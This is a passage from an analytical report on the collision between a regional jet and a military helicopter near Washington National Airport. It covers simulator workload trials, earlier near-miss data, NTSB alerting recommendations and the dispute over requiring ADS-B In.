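The extra time from the 59-second warning would have helped the pilots. The FAA estimates that a pilot needs about 12.5 seconds to recognise an approaching aircraft and avoid it, and in field trials cited by the NTSB, a traffic alert made visual searches eight times as effective. But Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* goes further than the evidence when it describes the warning as the difference between a near miss and a collision, because the pilots would still have had to find the helicopter and decide what to do.

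The 59-second alert would also have come before the busiest part of the approach. To measure the workload, investigators had two PSA crews fly the approach in a simulator and rate the effort on a scale from 1 (insignificant) to 10 (too much to continue). In the last two exercises, the investigators played radio recordings from the night of the accident, and in the last one they also added a TA at about the point where the accident crew received theirs.

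| Exercise | Crew 1, captain | Crew 1, first officer | Crew 2, captain | Crew 2, first officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approach to runway 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Circling to runway 33, with radio recordings | 4.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 7 |
| The same, with a TA | 5 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Investigators had told the pilots to search for traffic for five seconds after the traffic advisory (TA). The first crew's captain looked to the right, but only because he knew how the accident had happened. The second crew's aircraft was too high on the approach path by the time its captain began searching, and he decided to abandon the landing.

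Only four pilots took part, and the second crew did not know the approach. But all four expected the TA, and the simulator did not reproduce the gusting wind of that night, so the accident crew may have had a harder task. The sessions suggest that "Traffic, traffic" gives a crew too little information at this stage of a landing, which supports the case for alerts that include the traffic's direction.

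### The signs in earlier data

In 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers at the tower formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The FAA did not act on the proposal. It also refused to mark the areas of conflict as "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, because it used that term only for places on the ground. After the collision, the FAA could not produce records of the annual reviews that its rules required for the chart.

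Several databases contained evidence of the risk:

| Source and period | Finding near the airport |
|---|---|
| Airline flight data, 2021–2024 | 5,328 TAs and 78 RAs caused by helicopters |
| Radar data, October 2021–December 2024 | 15,214 events in which a helicopter and an airliner were within 1 nautical mile and 400 ft vertically |
| The same data, closer events | 85 within 1,500 ft horizontally and 200 ft vertically |
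| Radar data for Routes 1 and 4, January 2018–February 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 ft |
| Pilots' safety reports, February 2020–October 2024 | 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and aeroplanes |

Not all of these events were dangerous. The radar data do not show whether the pilots had the other aircraft in sight, and many probably did. But two-thirds of the RAs occurred at night, and in more than half of them the helicopter may have been above its permitted altitude.

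RAs were a poor guide to the risk closest to the runway. Washington had 13.9 RAs per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7, and ranked 114th of 257 airports. But height limits prevent the system from issuing RAs in the last part of an approach, where aircraft landing on runway 33 crossed the helicopter route. The limits therefore kept some of the evidence for changing them out of the RA data. TAs still occur in that part of the approach, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them in the flight data that safety analysts received, and PSA required its pilots to report only RAs.

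The FAA also had software that flagged risky encounters for its staff to review. Between June 2022 and May 2025, it flagged 874 encounters near the airport, and staff classified none as near midair collisions. According to the NTSB, the reviewers focused on whether anyone had broken the rules. Helicopter operators were mostly unaware that their aircraft were triggering RAs. One operator changed its procedures after finding out.

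### The recommendations on alerting

In March 2025 the FAA closed the section of Route 4 beside the airport, going further than the NTSB had asked in an urgent recommendation. This removed the particular conflict that led to the collision. In a letter of 17 February 2026, the NTSB (2026) sent the FAA 33 further recommendations, ten of which concern alerting and close encounters:

| Number | Request to the FAA |
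|---|---|
| A-26-29 | Make spoken TAs include the traffic's direction, relative height, distance and whether it is climbing or descending |
| A-26-30 | Require TCAS and ACAS X displays to show which way traffic is heading |
| A-26-31 | Require ADS-B In, with audible alerts, wherever aircraft must have ADS-B Out |
| A-26-32 and 33 | Require ACAS X on new aircraft that must carry TCAS, and retrofit it to existing ones |
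| A-26-34 and 35 | Study lower height limits for TAs and RAs in ACAS Xa, and require them if they prove safe |
| A-26-36 | Require ACAS Xr on helicopters in the airspace around the busiest airports, once its standard is published |
| A-26-37 | Define a close encounter objectively and publish a database of such events |
| A-26-38 | Promptly notify everyone involved in a near midair collision or an RA |

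The first two changes would be difficult to achieve with TCAS II alone, because its bearings can be wrong by one clock position (30 degrees) and are too imprecise to show which way another aircraft is heading. Both would probably require ADS-B In.

Equipment is a further obstacle. When the NTSB reported, there was no ACAS Xa hardware for the CRJ700, and ACAS Xr did not yet have a final standard. American Airlines had fitted ADS-B In to more than 300 Airbus A321s and found in trials that it made arrivals more efficient, but no certified version existed for the CRJ700.

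### The dispute over ADS-B In

The FAA has long resisted making ADS-B In compulsory. When it proposed to require ADS-B Out in 2007, it said that safety and efficiency did not require ADS-B In as well, and the NTSB objected. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to begin work on an ADS-B In rule for congested airspace, but repealed that instruction in 2018. After the Ketchikan collision of 2019, the NTSB asked for ADS-B In on sightseeing and other small commercial flights. The FAA replied as late as November 2024 that its existing requirements were adequate.

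The FAA's position seemed to soften after the Washington collision. At the NTSB's hearing, a senior FAA official said the agency supported requiring ADS-B In wherever aircraft must have ADS-B Out. But on 14 September 2026 the NTSB announced that 11 of the FAA's 33 replies to its recommendations were unacceptable, including the one on ADS-B In. According to Airways Magazine, the FAA had described its reviews of helicopter routes and a directive on separating helicopters from aeroplanes, but had not indicated whether it would write an ADS-B In rule. Better routes are arguably the more important remedy because they prevent conflicts, but they don't help when a pilot leaves the route or a controller makes a mistake.

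The armed forces' main objection is to ADS-B Out, on grounds of secrecy. A May 2024 agreement bars the FAA from requiring ADS-B equipment on special-mission aircraft, and the military can also leave ADS-B Out off aircraft it is about to retire. The Army treated even the accident helicopter's evaluation flight as sensitive, because it included training on routes to mission sites.

The Army also told crews not to change transponder modes in flight. The brigade's commander said this would keep pilots looking down for too long, but on this type of Black Hawk it took two button presses. The NTSB accepted that some missions need secrecy, but wanted crews to be able to switch on ADS-B Out during missions that did not. Secrecy is a much weaker argument against ADS-B In, which only receives signals.

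The House of Representatives passed the ALERT Act, while the Senate had a competing bill, the ROTOR Act. *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the leaders of the two chambers' transport committees announced an agreement in principle on civil aviation on 17 November 2026. Under the agreement, aircraft equipped with ADS-B Out would also have to carry ADS-B In. The Air Line Pilots Association, which represents PSA's pilots, welcomed the agreement but wanted the equipment built into the cockpit, with visual and audible alerts. The tablets in the helicopter show why, since they could receive traffic information but could not make the crew notice it.

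The agreement did not settle the requirements for military aircraft. The pilots' association wanted these aircraft to use both ADS-B Out and ADS-B In under FAA rules, and the armed services committees of both chambers had joined the negotiations. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, expected Congress to pass the legislation before its term ended in early January 2027.
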